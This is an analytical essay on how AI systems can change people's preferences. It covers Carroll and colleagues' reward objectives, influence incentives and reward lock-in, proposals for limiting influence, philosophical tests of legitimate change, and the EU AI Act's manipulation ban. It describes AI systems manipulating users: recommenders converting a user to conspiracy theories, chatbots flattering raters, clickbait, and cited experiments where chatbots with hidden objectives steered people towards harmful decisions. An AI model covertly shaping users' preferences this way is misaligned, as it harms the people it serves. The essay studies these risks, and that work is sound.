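| What the paper measured | Papers | Papers with a follow-up |
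|---|---|---|
| Behaviour outside XR | 27 | 8 |
| Intentions | 12 | 0 |
| Behaviour inside XR | 5 | 0 |
| Related measures, such as attitudes | 9 | 1 |

Intentions are a poor guide to behaviour. *Mind the Gap* cites research in which intentions explained only 28 per cent of the variation in what people later did. Some of the 27 papers in the first row, including the study of texting pedestrians, also relied on self-reports.

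Of the 19 papers that compared behaviour before and straight after the experience, 15 found an improvement. Of the eight that measured behaviour again later, five found a lasting benefit, two found none and one had mixed results. Eight of the 14 papers that compared extended reality (XR) with something else, such as a video or a lesson, found that XR changed behaviour more.

But Hirzle and colleagues counted every statistically significant result as a success, whatever the size of the effect, so a tiny improvement counted as much as a cure for a phobia. The count can also mislead if researchers publish their successes but not their failures. Williams, Chu and colleagues (2025), in *Nudging Into the Future of Immersive Reality*, found only seven tests of XR "nudges" for sustainable behaviour, meaning changes to how choices are presented that don't alter the options or incentives. The results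 were generally positive, but Meta, which sells headsets, funded the review. The review also describes a dispute about whether nudges work in general. One analysis found no evidence that they do after adjusting for unpublished results, while trials by government "nudge units", where selective publication was not a problem, found that they do.

In 31 of the 53 papers, the experience showed people the consequences of what they did, such as germs disappearing from their hands as they washed properly. In 16, people could compare their behaviour with an example or with someone else's, and in 14 they got feedback on how they were doing. The most common mechanism was knowledge, also in 31 papers. This makes it hard to find evidence of preference change in this research, because someone who washes her hands more carefully after seeing the germs may simply have learned where they were.

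### Did anyone's preferences change?

A participant who has just spent 15 minutes as a homeless person in virtual reality can probably guess why a researcher is offering her a petition about housing. Herrera and colleagues reduced the pressure to sign by leaving the room while people decided. People who had read the story could make the same guess, so guessing the purpose doesn't fully explain why the virtual-reality group signed more often. But the more elaborate headset experience may have made people feel that the researchers expected more of them. Waiting several weeks reduces the influence of passing thoughts, but participants still know that the researchers are the ones asking.

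Phobia treatment avoids many of these problems. A patient who boards a plane three months later is making a costly real-world choice, and is unlikely to be doing it to please a researcher. If she now flies to places she used to reach by train, her preferences have changed in the broad sense. But she went to a therapist to lose her fear, and she practised the exact situation she was afraid of, usually over several sessions. Her success shows that virtual experience can have lasting effects, but not that a virtual shop could give her a lasting taste for red jackets when she hadn't wanted her taste to change.

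As with social media feeds, long use may have effects that short experiments miss. The homelessness story lasted 15 minutes and the flying study about 20 minutes in total. Someone who wore a headset for an hour a day would, over a year, spend 1,460 times as long in it as Herrera and colleagues' participants did. To test for such effects, researchers would need to randomly assign headset use for months, wait, and then have participants make real choices in a neutral setting. Herrera and colleagues followed people for eight weeks, but their participants had only one session, and they chose whether to sign the petition, a decision that could leave them worse off, on the first day.

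## Which of a person's changing preferences should an AI system serve?

Suppose a long experiment showed that a year on the video platform had changed Ruth's preferences. In January she would have hated the thought of spending her evenings watching car-park arguments, but in December she enjoys them. The platform's designers would still have to decide which preferences to satisfy, because even perfect measurements of both would not resolve the conflict between them.

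Carroll and colleagues describe a harder case. Alice has health problems, so she asks her AI assistant to help her eat well and to refuse any later request for unhealthy food. Later, she tells it to forget that instruction and order a burger. Suppose the assistant was rewarded in training for her eventual satisfaction, and learned that soothing her worries about her health satisfied her more than encouraging her to eat well. Alice ends up eating badly and is content with both her diet and how the assistant treated her, though she would have been horrified by this outcome when she gave the original instruction.

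### A model in which the system can change the person

To describe such cases, Carroll and colleagues use a Dynamic Reward Markov Decision Process, or DR-MDP. It has five parts:

M = ⟨S, Θ, A, T, R_θ⟩

S is the set of situations the world can be in, and A is the set of actions the system can take. Θ is the set of "cognitive states" the person can be in. A cognitive state θ includes anything that affects how she would rate the system's actions, such as her preferences, beliefs and emotions. R_θ(s, a, s′) is the rating that she would give in state θ to a step in which the system takes action a and the situation changes from s to s′. Finally, T gives the probability of each possible next situation and next cognitive state:

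T(sₜ₊₁, θₜ₊₁ | sₜ, θₜ, aₜ)

The system's action aₜ therefore affects who will do the rating later. A single step can also have several ratings, since Ruth in January has a view about how she should spend her evenings in December. A designer could instead use an ordinary model with one reward function and treat Ruth's cognitive state as part of the situation, but would still have to decide whose rating to use for each step.

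Sometimes it doesn't matter which of a person's preferences the system serves, because one policy (a rule for choosing actions) is best by the preferences the person would have in each cognitive state they could reach. Carroll and colleagues call a case normatively ambiguous when no such policy exists.

The main example is a person named Bob. At each step, the system can show Bob conspiracy theories or do nothing. If it shows them, he becomes or remains a conspiracy theorist. If it does nothing, he returns to his ordinary state or stays in it. Ordinary Bob gives a step 10 points if the system leaves him alone and −100 if it shows him conspiracy theories. Converted Bob gives it −100 if the system leaves him alone and 100 if it shows him more. Ordinary Bob therefore wants the system never to show him this material, even if he has become a conspiracy theorist, while converted Bob wants it always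 to do so, even if he has stopped being one.

### Four ways to add up Bob's ratings

The table compares four objectives over ten steps, starting with ordinary Bob. In it, rₜ(θ) is the rating that Bob in state θ gives to step t, and θ₀, θₜ and θ_H are his states at the start, at step t and at the end. Myopic reward counts only the current step.

| Objective | What the system maximises | Score if it leaves Bob alone | Score if it converts him |
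|---|---|---|---|
| Real-time reward | Σ rₜ(θₜ) | 100 | 800 |
| Final reward | Σ rₜ(θ_H) | 100 | 1,000 |
| Initial reward | Σ rₜ(θ₀) | 100 | −1,000 |
| Myopic reward | rₜ(θₜ) | 10 | −100 |

Real-time reward scores each step by Bob's rating at the time. Converting him scores -100 at the first step and 100 at each of the other nine. This is worse than leaving him alone over two steps (0 against 20) but better over three (100 against 30). Carroll and colleagues think recommenders trained by reinforcement learning come closest to this objective, because they count each click when it happens.

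Under final reward, everything that happened is rated by the preferences Bob has at the end. Converting him earns a high score even if there is only one step, because the converted Bob gives his own conversion 100 points. The usual way of training chatbots on human ratings resembles this objective, because people judge a reply after reading it, when it may already have persuaded or flattered them.

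A system that maximises initial reward leaves Bob alone, but only because he started as ordinary Bob. If the system first meets him as a conspiracy theorist, it will keep showing him conspiracy theories. If he loses interest, it will convert him again, even though he now objects. Carroll and colleagues call this reward lock-in. Asking Bob again from time to time may not help, because converted Bob will say that he wants to stay as he is. A company could end up with this objective by fitting a reward model to a user once and then training a chatbot to maximise it. A therapy chatbot trained this way might keep encouraging unhealthy patterns of thought that the user approved of when the model was fitted, even if the user would otherwise have come to question them.

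Myopic reward leaves ordinary Bob alone too, because converting him costs 100 immediately. It also keeps converted Bob converted, since that earns 100 immediately.

Under initial reward, an assistant can also move a person away from the preferences it is meant to serve. Derek's greatest ambition is to be a poet, even if it won't make him happy. His assistant can motivate him to become one, but once he does, he hates the life and rates each further step at −10. Under initial reward, the assistant pushes him into poetry and keeps him there, because it judges every step by the ambition he started with, however miserable he has become. Under real-time reward, it leaves him alone. Under final reward, it keeps him writing until the last step and then stops encouraging him, so that he regains his old ambition and rates his years as a poet highly.

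Real-time reward adds ordinary Bob's ratings to converted Bob's, which makes sense only if a point means the same to both of them, and nobody knows how to check that. Someone might defend it by saying that Bob would have rated the first exposure lower if conversion were really so bad for him. Over ten steps, a rating below −800 for that exposure would be enough to prevent his conversion. But converted Bob could then rate each exposure at 200, and ordinary Bob would have to go lower still. Carroll and colleagues point out that this escalation has no natural end.

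The same ratings can fit a case that seems very different. Diana is tired and scrolling on her couch. Her AI trainer can nudge her to exercise, which she resents and rates at −100. Once she has some energy, she rates such nudges at 100 and wants the trainer to nudge her whenever she is tired. Many people would want the system to nudge Diana but not to convert Bob. No rule that considers only the ratings and how actions change them can treat the two cases differently, because they are identical in both respects.

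The numbers may leave out something relevant, such as whether the system deceived Bob. Carroll and colleagues accept this, but doubt that designers could get people to express everything relevant as ratings. If they are right, designers also need a test for which ways of influencing people are legitimate.

### Why neither a long nor a short horizon is safe

Carroll and colleagues prove that real-time reward creates an influence incentive in a fairly broad class of cases. Their theorem covers a person with two possible cognitive states, where the outcome of each action is certain. The system can move her from one state to the other with a particular action, but it can't move her back.

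The theorem compares two long-run averages. The first is the reward per step that the system could earn after changing her, according to her new ratings. The second is the most it could earn per step without ever changing her, according to her original ratings. If the first exceeds the second by more than some margin ε and the horizon is long enough, every optimal policy changes her.

The reason, as with the recommender that gave up 30 clicks to gain 3 a day, is that the loss from making the change is limited while the benefit keeps growing. The theorem doesn't cover Bob, because he can go back to his ordinary state, but the same reasoning applies to him.

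The theorem doesn't show that the change is bad, since it applies equally to a tutor who teaches a child to enjoy mathematics. It also doesn't show that a system would find the best policy in training.

A short horizon prevents some of this influence but encourages clickbait. Suppose an honest headline gets 5 clicks a day. A misleading one gets 8, but it leaves the user so disillusioned that she clicks only once the next day. A system that counts only today's clicks will choose the misleading headline. One that counts both days' clicks will start with the honest one, because starting with the misleading one gets only 9 clicks, while two honest headlines would get 10.

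The system's behavior also depends on whether it stops after two days or makes a new two-day plan every morning. If it stops, its best plan is to use the misleading headline on the last day, when losing the user's trust can no longer affect its results. If it plans again each morning, it always puts off the misleading headline until the next day and never uses it.

According to Carroll and colleagues, YouTube explored longer planning horizons partly to avoid clickbait. But a system that plans further ahead can also find slower ways to influence users, such as gradually making viewing compulsive. Carroll and colleagues also construct an artificial case in which influence is optimal at every odd horizon and at no even one. A designer therefore can't assume that lengthening or shortening the horizon will always reduce influence.

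### Four more cautious objectives

Carroll and colleagues compare four other objectives, most of which try to limit influence directly or to choose the right preferences in advance.

| Objective | What the system maximises | Main problem |
|---|---|---|
| Natural-shifts reward | Σₜ Σ_θ (probability that θₜ = θ if the system does nothing) × rₜ(θ) | Can still cause harmful influence |
| Constrained real-time reward | Σ rₜ(θₜ), using only policies under which preferences develop as they would if the system did nothing | Rules out beneficial influence |
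| Privileged reward | Σ rₜ(θ*), for one chosen state θ* | Somebody has to choose θ* |
| ParetoUD | No single total: every θ must rate the policy at least as highly as doing nothing, and no other such policy may be better for one θ without being worse for another | Often permits only doing nothing |

Natural-shifts reward uses the preferences that the person would have had without the system. Unlike initial reward, it allows her to change her mind, and the system gains nothing by making her easier to please. But it fails both Derek and the reader of misleading headlines. Derek would have kept his ambition without the assistant, so the system uses that ambition to rate his life as a poet and pushes him into it. The reader would have kept trusting headlines if the platform had shown her only honest ones, so the system scores every misleading headline as though she still trusted it.

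Constrained real-time reward avoids both failures by forbidding the system from changing how a person's preferences develop. It leaves Bob and Derek alone and gives the reader honest news. However, it would also stop a therapist's chatbot from helping someone overcome a fear, or a tutor from interesting a pupil in a new subject, unless these changes would have happened anyway.

Privileged reward uses one set of preferences, θ*, that the designer considers correct. Some philosophers have suggested using the preferences of an ideal observer who is fully informed, impartial and calm. The AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky proposed something similar in 2004, based on what people would want if they knew more and thought faster. Nobody can put a real person into such a state and ask her, so designers would have to guess her answer. Even a good choice of θ* might not protect the person from ending up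 like Derek, since satisfying θ* may require turning her into someone who no longer has those preferences.

ParetoUD combines Pareto efficiency with "unambiguous desirability", which requires that every version of the person be at least as well off, by her own ratings, as if the system had done nothing. None of the other seven objectives guarantees this. Suppose a system that teaches Italian would make Ruth love the language. In January, she thinks the lessons are slightly better than no lessons, and once she loves Italian, she thinks they are much better. ParetoUD allows the system to teach her, even though this changes what she wants.

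The drawback of ParetoUD is that every possible self of the person has a veto. Ordinary Bob vetoes any exposure to conspiracy theories, so the system can only leave him alone. If it could also help him check facts, converted Bob might veto that, even though he will never exist unless the system creates him. Kanwal and Tran object that ParetoUD would often recommend inaction in practice. The criticism is fair when a person's possible selves disagree sharply, but when they all prefer some other policy to inaction, the efficiency requirement rules out inaction.

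ParetoUD, natural-shifts reward and constrained real-time reward all require the designer to define "doing nothing". This is hard for a recommender, because showing videos in any order is an action. Carroll and colleagues treat honest news as the default in the clickbait example, but admit that this is somewhat arbitrary.

### What philosophers say about changing selves

Carroll and colleagues adapted Derek's story from Derek Parfit's *Reasons and Persons* (1984). In Parfit's version, a young man wanted most of all to be a poet, and this desire wasn't conditional on his continuing to have it. Now he is older and no longer wants to be a poet. Parfit asks whether the old desire gives him any reason to write poems. Most people would say it doesn't. But this is hard to explain for someone who thinks that a good life consists of getting what you want, and that every part of a life matters equally.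 On that view, a strong desire that lasted for years should give him some reason to write poems.

One explanation is that the man has changed his mind about what is worth doing, and so regards his old ambition as a mistake. This is more convincing for ideals than for tastes. It also doesn't settle whether an outsider should side with the earlier or the later self, as another of Parfit's cases shows. A young Russian nobleman with socialist ideals expects to inherit large estates and plans to give them to the peasants. He fears that he will become more selfish with age, so he signs a document giving the land away, which only his wife can revoke, and makes her promise not to, even if he later begs her. When he does ask, she may reasonably think that she owes it to the young man he was to refuse. When Alice orders the burger, her assistant is in a similar position, although a craving for fast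 food is weaker evidence of a changed person than the loss of a lifelong ideal.

L. A. Paul's *Transformative Experience* (2014) is about choices where someone can't know in advance what the outcome will be like for her. Paul imagines a person deciding whether to become a vampire. Her friends who have become vampires all say they love it, but becoming vampires changed their preferences. Having a first child may be similar, because it can teach a parent what parenthood is like and change what she cares about. Paul argues that people can't make such choices in the usual way, by imagining each outcome and estimating how much they would value it. Instead, they can ask whether they want to discover who they would become.

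Critics such as Elizabeth Harman reply that people can learn a lot about an experience from the testimony of others who have had it. A woman has some evidence about how she would feel about having children if most parents like her are glad they had them. This is a good reply to the claim that she can't know how satisfied she would be, but it doesn't explain why the satisfaction of the person she would become should decide her choice. The vampires' testimony has the same weakness as final reward. If the change itself makes people approve of it, their approval is poor evidence that it was good for the people they used to be.

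In *Choosing for Changing Selves* (2019), Richard Pettigrew proposes that a person should choose by a weighted average of what her past, present and future selves value. This avoids giving one moment of her life complete control, but the answer can depend heavily on the weights. Suppose ordinary Bob has a weight of w and converted Bob has the rest. The value of each step is then

showing him conspiracy theories: −100w + 100(1 − w)

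leaving him alone: 10w − 100(1 − w)

With equal weights, these come to 0 and −45, so the system should convert him. It should leave him alone only if ordinary Bob has more than about 65 per cent of the weight.

That calculation counts converted Bob's preferences even if he never exists. If only the selves who would exist count, leaving Bob alone is worth 10 points a step, because only ordinary Bob rates it. Showing him conspiracy theories is still worth 0 with equal weights, so the system should now leave him alone. The weighted average can't guide the system until somebody decides whether merely possible selves count. As with real-time reward, a point also may not mean the same to both Bobs.

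Pettigrew's proposal is about how a person should choose for herself. When Ruth decides whether to have a child, she can decide how much weight to give her later self. If a platform decides for her, it also chooses the weights, and it may earn more from one of her possible selves than from another.

### Limiting how preferences develop

With Constructive Alignment, Kanwal and Tran try to avoid choosing one authoritative set of preferences. The system tries to improve a user's well-being, which it can only estimate, while staying within limits on how it may change her. They call these limits "meta-preferences", though a designer would impose them whether or not the user held them.

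One of them, bounded influence, compares the person's expected preferences under the system's policy π with her expected preferences under a baseline policy π₀:

Δ(t) = d(E_π[θₜ], E_π₀[θₜ])

Here d is a measure of distance. A policy is acceptable only if the total of Δ(t) over the whole interaction is at most B, the influence budget, and Δ(t) never exceeds a second limit, δ_max.

Suppose Bob's state is measured on a scale from 0 (his ordinary state) to 1 (a committed conspiracy theorist), and he would stay at 0 under the baseline. If the system converts him at once and keeps him converted for ten steps, his distance from the baseline adds up to 10. This isn't allowed with a budget of 2 and a δ_max of 0.3. Keeping him at 0.2 for ten steps is allowed, because it adds up to exactly 2.

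The formula has some odd consequences. It counts a change again at every step for which it lasts, so over 100 steps the same shift of 0.2 would add up to 20. If the tutor gives Ruth a lasting love of Italian, the total will eventually exceed any fixed limit on it, even if she is glad of the change. Kanwal and Tran also intend δ_max to limit how fast preferences change, but Δ(t) measures how far preferences are from the baseline, not how far they moved in the last step. A system that shifted Bob's preferences by only 0.01 a step would break the limit at step 31. And because the formula compares averages, it could show no influence from a system that was equally likely to push a moderate voter left or right. Carroll and colleagues' definition of influence would detect this because it compares the probabilities of all the ways preferences might develop.

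A designer could repair these faults, but reflective endorsement has a deeper problem. This limit concerns how dissatisfied the person is, at the end, with what happened:

D(τ; θ_T) ≤ ε

Here τ is everything that happened during the interaction, θ_T is the person's preference state at the end, and ε is how much dissatisfaction the designer will tolerate. D is high if the person would have preferred some readily available alternative. Once converted, Bob would not have preferred one, so his conversion easily passes the test. Reflective endorsement can therefore detect changes that people regret, but it misses any change that also removes the regret.

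Epistemic integrity is the most useful of Kanwal and Tran's other limits for Bob's case. It forbids the system from acting in ways expected to increase factual errors in the beliefs that shape a person's preferences. If the conspiracy theories are false, this rules out converting Bob but allows the trainer to nudge Diana. The DR-MDP could not distinguish these cases because it includes beliefs in the cognitive state, whereas Kanwal and Tran model them separately. The remaining two limits discourage the system from setting a person's short-term wants against her deeper values, and from closing off her options when it is unsure what she wants.

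Kanwal and Tran leave open who should set B, δ_max and ε and who should choose the baseline, and they say these questions involve value judgements. By default the developer would decide, and a company that profits from influence would have a reason to choose generous limits and a convenient baseline. Kanwal and Tran sensibly suggest, for example, comparing an educational system with a human tutor instead of with no intervention, but a video platform could similarly compare itself with a more addictive rival. Letting Ruth set her own limits would be better in some ways, but her views about the limits may change along with her other preferences, so the designer would still have to decide whether she can relax in December the limits she chose in January.

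The tightest limits on how much a system may change a person's preferences aren't always the best. Kanwal and Tran acknowledge that a baseline of no intervention is inadequate when a person's existing path involves addiction, discrimination or violence. In those cases, a system might have to change her preferences to protect her ability to run her own life.

### When society's values change too

A person may need to change because the world around her has changed. Tomašev and colleagues study this with a model of personal assistants that learn their users' values and also influence them. In its simplest form, with one user, the model has two equations:

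rate of change of V = α(M − V) + w(E − V)

rate of change of M = λ(V − M)

V stands for the user's values, M for the assistant's picture of them, and E for the values that would best suit current conditions. The user learns from experience at rate w, and the assistant updates M at rate λ. The assistant also pulls V back towards M with strength α. Tomašev and colleagues call α "alignment strength", but acknowledge that this is an unusual use of the term and that the pull could be seen as a kind of AI influence.

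If E moves at a steady speed v, the user eventually follows it at a constant distance:

(v/w) × (1 + α/λ)

With the simulations' default values for α and λ, both 0.1, the assistant doubles the distance. If α were 0.5, the distance would be six times as large as without the assistant. Tomašev and colleagues prove that the combined error of the user and the assistant always increases with α in this simplified case. This is unsurprising, because the model assumes that the assistant pulls people towards their past. Less obviously, the gap between the user and the assistant's picture of her is v/λ, however strong the pull. She may therefore trust an assistant that fits her well without noticing how far it is holding her back.

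Tomašev and colleagues also simulated a sudden change in conditions. People whose assistants had an α of 0.1 recovered quickly, while those with an α of 0.5 remained badly adapted and kept using their assistants. They describe this second group as trapped. But in the two-equation version with default learning rates, these people would recover eventually. The slowest part of the gap would shrink by about 63 per cent every 128 steps, compared with every 46 steps for an α of 0.1. The simulation stopped 120 steps after the change.

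The effect is larger if institutions follow what people want, because people who change slowly then slow their institutions too. Tomašev and colleagues call this "double stagnation". For example, if institutions respond to people as quickly as people learn from experience, conditions change at half the speed they otherwise would, even without assistants. With α equal to λ, the speed falls from half to a third.

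These results come from equations and simulated people, and they assume that E is the right direction to move in. Tomašev and colleagues accept that it may not be. If a society became more tolerant of cruelty, an assistant that held people to their old values might protect them. In Pettigrew's terms, an assistant that learns only from the past gives all the weight to past selves and none to future ones, which is a mistake only if future selves deserve some weight.

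Tomašev and colleagues suggest that whenever a user's values are far from E, the values she ought to be moving towards, the assistant should influence her less and update its model of her more quickly. In their simulation, this frees the user to adapt. But a real assistant would have to estimate E, and a designer who knew E could have used those values as the privileged preferences from the start. Updating the model more quickly doesn't require knowing E, but it makes the assistant follow whatever the user currently wants, including anything another system has just taught her to want.

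## When is it acceptable for a system to change someone's preferences?

Suppose Ruth uses four apps for a year, and each changes what she wants. A language tutor picks songs and stories to suit her, and she comes to love Italian. A therapy app leads her across virtual bridges until she stops dreading heights, and she starts walking to work over a real bridge. A casino game pays out at unpredictable moments, and she begins to crave the next spin. A news feed shows her whatever makes her angriest, and she comes to enjoy despising people who vote differently. Most people would welcome the first two changes and object to the other two, but Ruth may have changed equally in all four cases, and all four companies may have profited.

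### Asking her afterwards

One test is whether Ruth approves of the change afterward. In a 1971 essay, the philosopher Harry Frankfurt compared two drug addicts with the same craving. One wishes the craving did not drive him, and the other is glad that it does. For Frankfurt, whether a desire is someone's own depends on how it fits with what that person wants to want, not on where it came from. If Ruth hates her craving for the casino game, the game fails this test.

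The test fails for the feed, as it did for Bob the conspiracy theorist, because the influence that changes the person's preferences also produces the approval. After a year, Ruth may think her anger is justified and be grateful to the feed for informing her. *Characterizing Manipulation from AI Systems* (Carroll, Chan and colleagues, 2023) suggests that platforms could ask users afterwards whether they approve of a change. But it warns that some users' wishes conflict with platforms' interests, and that respecting certain wishes may be unethical. Regret is better evidence than approval, because if Ruth regrets her craving for the casino game, she does so despite everything the game did to make her enjoy playing.

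### Asking her beforehand

Consent in advance avoids this problem, because the person gives it before the system has influenced them. The therapy app clearly meets this standard, since Ruth downloaded it to lose her fear. Carroll and colleagues think someone could also meaningfully consent to a recommender's influence, for example by asking the recommender to make them more interested in mathematics.

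Ruth signed up for an AI language tutor so that she could order dinner in Rome, and through it she came to love Italian poetry. She hadn't asked for that change, and she could not have known beforehand what it would be like. A rule requiring her consent to each particular change would have prevented it, and good teachers and new friends would often break the same rule.

She might instead consent to a process, such as a year of lessons, whatever the result. But she also agreed to play the casino game and accepted terms that said the feed would be personalised. A rule that allows the tutor on this basis seems to allow the game and the feed too, unless it also requires that she could see the risk and can still leave.

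A person's earlier self isn't always the better judge of a preference change. A man who grew up despising a minority might refuse in advance anything that would reduce his prejudice. ParetoUD would let him block such a change, because it gives every possible version of a person a veto.

### A process that she could know about

In *Sour Grapes* (1983), the political theorist Jon Elster discusses the fable of a fox who can't reach some grapes and decides that they are sour. Elster calls this an adaptive preference, because the fox unconsciously adjusts his wants to what he can get. Ruth would be doing the same if the video platform stopped showing her documentaries and she gradually concluded that they had been dull anyway. Elster argues that satisfying such preferences can't justify the arrangement that produced them. He contrasts them with preferences that result from "character planning",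 in which a person deliberately trains herself to want something different. He also suggests a way to tell adaptation from learning. A preference learned from experience should persist when a person's options change, whereas the fox may want the grapes again as soon as someone lowers the branch.

Ben Colburn argues in a 2011 paper that adaptation undermines autonomy because it depends on covert influence, in which the person can't be aware of the real explanation for her preference. If the fox in Aesop's fable realised that he despised the grapes only because they were out of reach, he could hardly go on despising them. Franklin and colleagues conclude that on this account manipulation and induced addiction are unacceptable, while learning and character planning are acceptable.

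This suggests asking whether an influence would still work if the system explained it. The tutor could tell Ruth that it chose love songs because she likes them, and she would enjoy them just as much. The therapy app could explain that repeated exposure reduces fear, and the exposure would still work. But if the feed labelled a post "chosen because it will infuriate you", the post would probably infuriate people less.

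Ruth can read how the casino game times its payouts and still crave the next spin, just as people in virtual reality still experience illusions they know are illusions. Awareness is therefore not enough, and the test must also cover whether she can act on what she knows.

Requiring people to know where their preferences came from would be too strict, since few could explain why they like the food they grew up with. Most would still like it if they found out, so the preference passes a weaker test of whether the influence depends on their ignorance. Gruesome photographs on cigarette packets are a harder case, because they may work through fear without giving smokers new information. Carroll and colleagues point out that such images are not rational persuasion but don't seem clearly manipulative either.

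Someone also has to decide what counts as proper reflection. Franklin and colleagues object that the usual standard of calm, informed thought is itself a meta-preference, and that some people feel their true preferences emerge in the more emotional parts of life.

### Whether the change is good for her

A fourth test is whether Ruth is better off by a standard that does not depend on what she now wants, such as her health, her savings or her friendships. The economist Amartya Sen argued that people who have been poor or oppressed for a long time may learn to want very little, so their contentment is a poor guide to how well they live. By the same reasoning, if Ruth has spent her rent on the casino game, the game has harmed her even if she is delighted with it.

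The usual objection is paternalism, since someone other than Ruth decides what is good for her. Richard Thaler and Cass Sunstein tried to answer this objection with "libertarian paternalism", which guides people towards their own goals without coercion and without changing those goals. For example, a shop can put fruit at eye level to help Ruth eat better if she already wants to. But the approach offers little help when her goals change. Sunstein and L. A. Paul acknowledged in 2019 that if people would approve of either outcome once they had experienced it, judging their welfare by their own standards gives no single answer.

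The feed raises a different problem. Ruth may lose sleep and a few friends over her anger, but people angry about real injustices have sometimes ended them. We can't use a welfare standard to judge whether her anger is good for her without taking some view of whether it is justified, and few people would want a platform to decide that.

| Change | Does she approve afterwards? | Did she agree beforehand? | Could she know how it works and still accept or resist it? | Does it benefit her? |
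|---|---|---|---|---|
| Love of Italian | Yes | Only to lessons | Yes | Yes |
| Loss of a fear | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Craving for a casino game | Often not | Only to playing | She could know, but not easily resist | No |
| Enjoyment of anger | Often | No | Perhaps not | Disputed |

None of the four tests gives the verdict most people would give in every case, but they work better together. Ruth never agreed to love Italian, but that matters little because the tutor needed neither secrecy nor compulsion and she is better off. Her approval of the feed counts for little because the feed helped to produce it. The case against the feed therefore rests mainly on her lack of consent and on whether it relied on her not knowing how it chose its posts. A benefit does not excuse every method. Ruth wanted to like wholemeal bread, but she would still object to the supermarket's hidden images.

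### What makes an influence manipulative?

Carroll and colleagues reviewed earlier attempts to define manipulation by AI and found four recurring elements: incentive, intent, covertness and harm. They do not combine these into their own definition, because each element causes problems.

Designers can help prevent manipulation by looking for a system's incentives to manipulate people and trying to remove them. But as with recommenders, a system may never learn to act on such an incentive, and it can also manipulate people without one. For example, a language model can pick up manipulative techniques from novels and web pages in its training data.

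Requiring intent is meant to separate systematic patterns from accidents. Without this requirement, a definition might include a system that harmed someone once while trying out random actions. Carroll and colleagues say that a system has intent if one can understand it as reasoning or planning about how its behaviour affects some objective. This leaves open whether the system has a mind, and they stress that its designers remain responsible for it. Researchers disagree about how to measure intent. One proposal is to change the effects of a system's actions and see whether it adapts. The recommender in Kasirzadeh and Evans's simulation behaved as this test would require, leaving alone the centrist user it could not polarise.

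Covertness is the degree to which a person is unaware of how a system is trying to change her. Carroll and colleagues think manipulation probably requires it. If she knows about the influence, they call it persuasion when she accepts it and coercion when she doesn't. The casino game fits neither category well. Ruth knows how it works and hasn't really accepted the craving, but nobody has taken away her other options, as usually happens in coercion. It is also unclear how much a person must know for the influence not to be covert. A user might not know how a feed ranks posts, how its developers trained it, or that an algorithm is operating at all, and even the developers may not understand every strategy the algorithm has learned.

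*Strengthening the EU AI Act* (2023) accepts covertness as a good proxy for manipulation but warns that relying on it can backfire. Covertness remains central in *DISARM-ing the Hidden Puppetmaster* (2026), which defines AI manipulation as covertly steering a user towards an objective hidden from her. The paper cites experiments by Sabour and others in which chatbots with hidden objectives steered people towards harmful financial and emotional decisions without being told which tactics to use.

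Including harm in the definition of manipulation keeps it focused on what people worry about, but it leaves out manipulation that helps its target and requires someone to decide which changes are harmful. Carroll and colleagues mention people who registered as organ donors because of the default on a form. Some would call this beneficial manipulation, while others would say that bypassing people's judgement harms them even when the result is good. To avoid this disagreement, some researchers have proposed counting all intentional influence as manipulation. But that would include software that orders maths exercises to help a pupil learn, which has to influence her to be useful.

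### What the AI Act prohibits

The European Union's ban on manipulative AI has applied since February 2025. Article 5(1)(a), in *Chapter II* of the EU AI Act, covers systems that use subliminal, purposefully manipulative or deceptive techniques. The technique must aim to materially distort people's behaviour, or have that effect, by appreciably impairing their ability to make an informed decision. It must thereby lead them to take a decision "that they would not have otherwise taken", and that decision must cause significant harm or be reasonably likely to. According to *Prohibited practices*, a page from the German regulator Bundesnetzagentur, the ban applies only when all these conditions are met.

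Article 5(1)(b) deals with systems that exploit people's vulnerabilities due to age, disability, or a specific social or economic situation. It requires distorted behaviour and significant harm, but not a hidden technique or an impaired decision. A casino game that targeted people in debt could fall under this paragraph even if it explained its payouts in full.

Of Carroll and colleagues' four elements, the law ignores incentives and makes harm essential. The techniques must be "purposefully" manipulative, but they need not be intended to distort behaviour, as long as they have that effect. They also need not be fully covert. According to the Future of Privacy Forum's *Red Lines under the EU AI Act*, the ban extends to people who know that a technique is subliminal but can't resist it. Recital 29 of the EU AI Act, which helps to interpret the ban, names virtual reality as a technology that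 could make such techniques easier to use.

In February 2025 the Commission explained its reading of the ban in *EU Commission Guidelines on Prohibited AI Practices Established by the AI Act*, which is not legally binding. The guidelines distinguish manipulation from "lawful persuasion", which is transparent and respects people's autonomy. But because of the harm condition, a practice can fall outside the ban without being lawful persuasion. Privacy World's *The European Commission's Guidance on Prohibited AI Practices* (2025) notes that the guidelines could be read as permitting manipulation beyond a person's awareness if it is meant to benefit them. On that reading, the supermarket would be allowed to flash its images of wholemeal bread.

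Critics think slow preference change also escapes the ban. Suppose the feed makes Ruth slightly angrier every day, and in December she shares a vicious post about her opponents. She has read and understood the post, and it expresses what she now feels, so it is hard to identify an uninformed decision. No single day's posts did significant harm either. *Strengthening the EU AI Act*, published while the law was still a draft, recommended that "behaviour" include preferences, because behaviour and preferences affect each other.

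The final law partly meets this criticism. Recital 29 says that harm may accumulate over time, so a regulator need not find a single harmful event. The Future of Privacy Forum also reports that the guidelines do not limit the ban on subliminal techniques to those that influence decision-making. But the regulator must still show that the feed used a prohibited technique, and ranking posts by predicted clicks may not be one. The regulator must also show significant harm. The recital refers mainly to harm to people's health or finances, so contempt for the other party might not qualify.

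The argument against a broader ban is that it would catch ordinary advertising and education, which also set out to change what people want. Recital 29 protects lawful medical treatment and common, legitimate commercial practices such as advertising. Inside Privacy's *European Commission Guidelines on Prohibited AI Practices* explains that the guidelines do not treat personalised advertisements as manipulative in themselves. The objection is convincing against banning preference change as such, but weaker against adding preferences to the present text, because a language tutor that uses no deceptive technique and does no significant harm would remain legal. However, the addition would achieve less than its supporters might hope, since the feed could still escape the ban for the same two reasons.

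### The proposed Digital Fairness Act

On 11 November 2026 the Commission proposed a consumer law that would restrict some manipulation even when it causes no significant harm. According to the EU Internet Law & Policy Blog's *The Digital Fairness Act* (2026), Article 10 would forbid any business from running an online interface if it would probably mislead consumers, manipulate them or substantially distort their economic decisions in some other way. The Digital Services Act has a similar rule, but only for online platforms. The Commission left out a general ban on personalised advertising that exploits consumers' vulnerabilities, although its impact assessment had favoured one.

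The rules on addictive design come closer to preference change. If a company intends a service to encourage compulsive or excessive use, or could reasonably foresee that it would, the company must let users switch off certain features. National Law Review's *The Digital Fairness Act* lists autoplay, endless content, notifications unrelated to the user's own activity, rewards for regular use, and features that simulate personal relationships. A breach would count as unfair in itself, so an authority would not have to show the feature was likely to distort anyone's decision.

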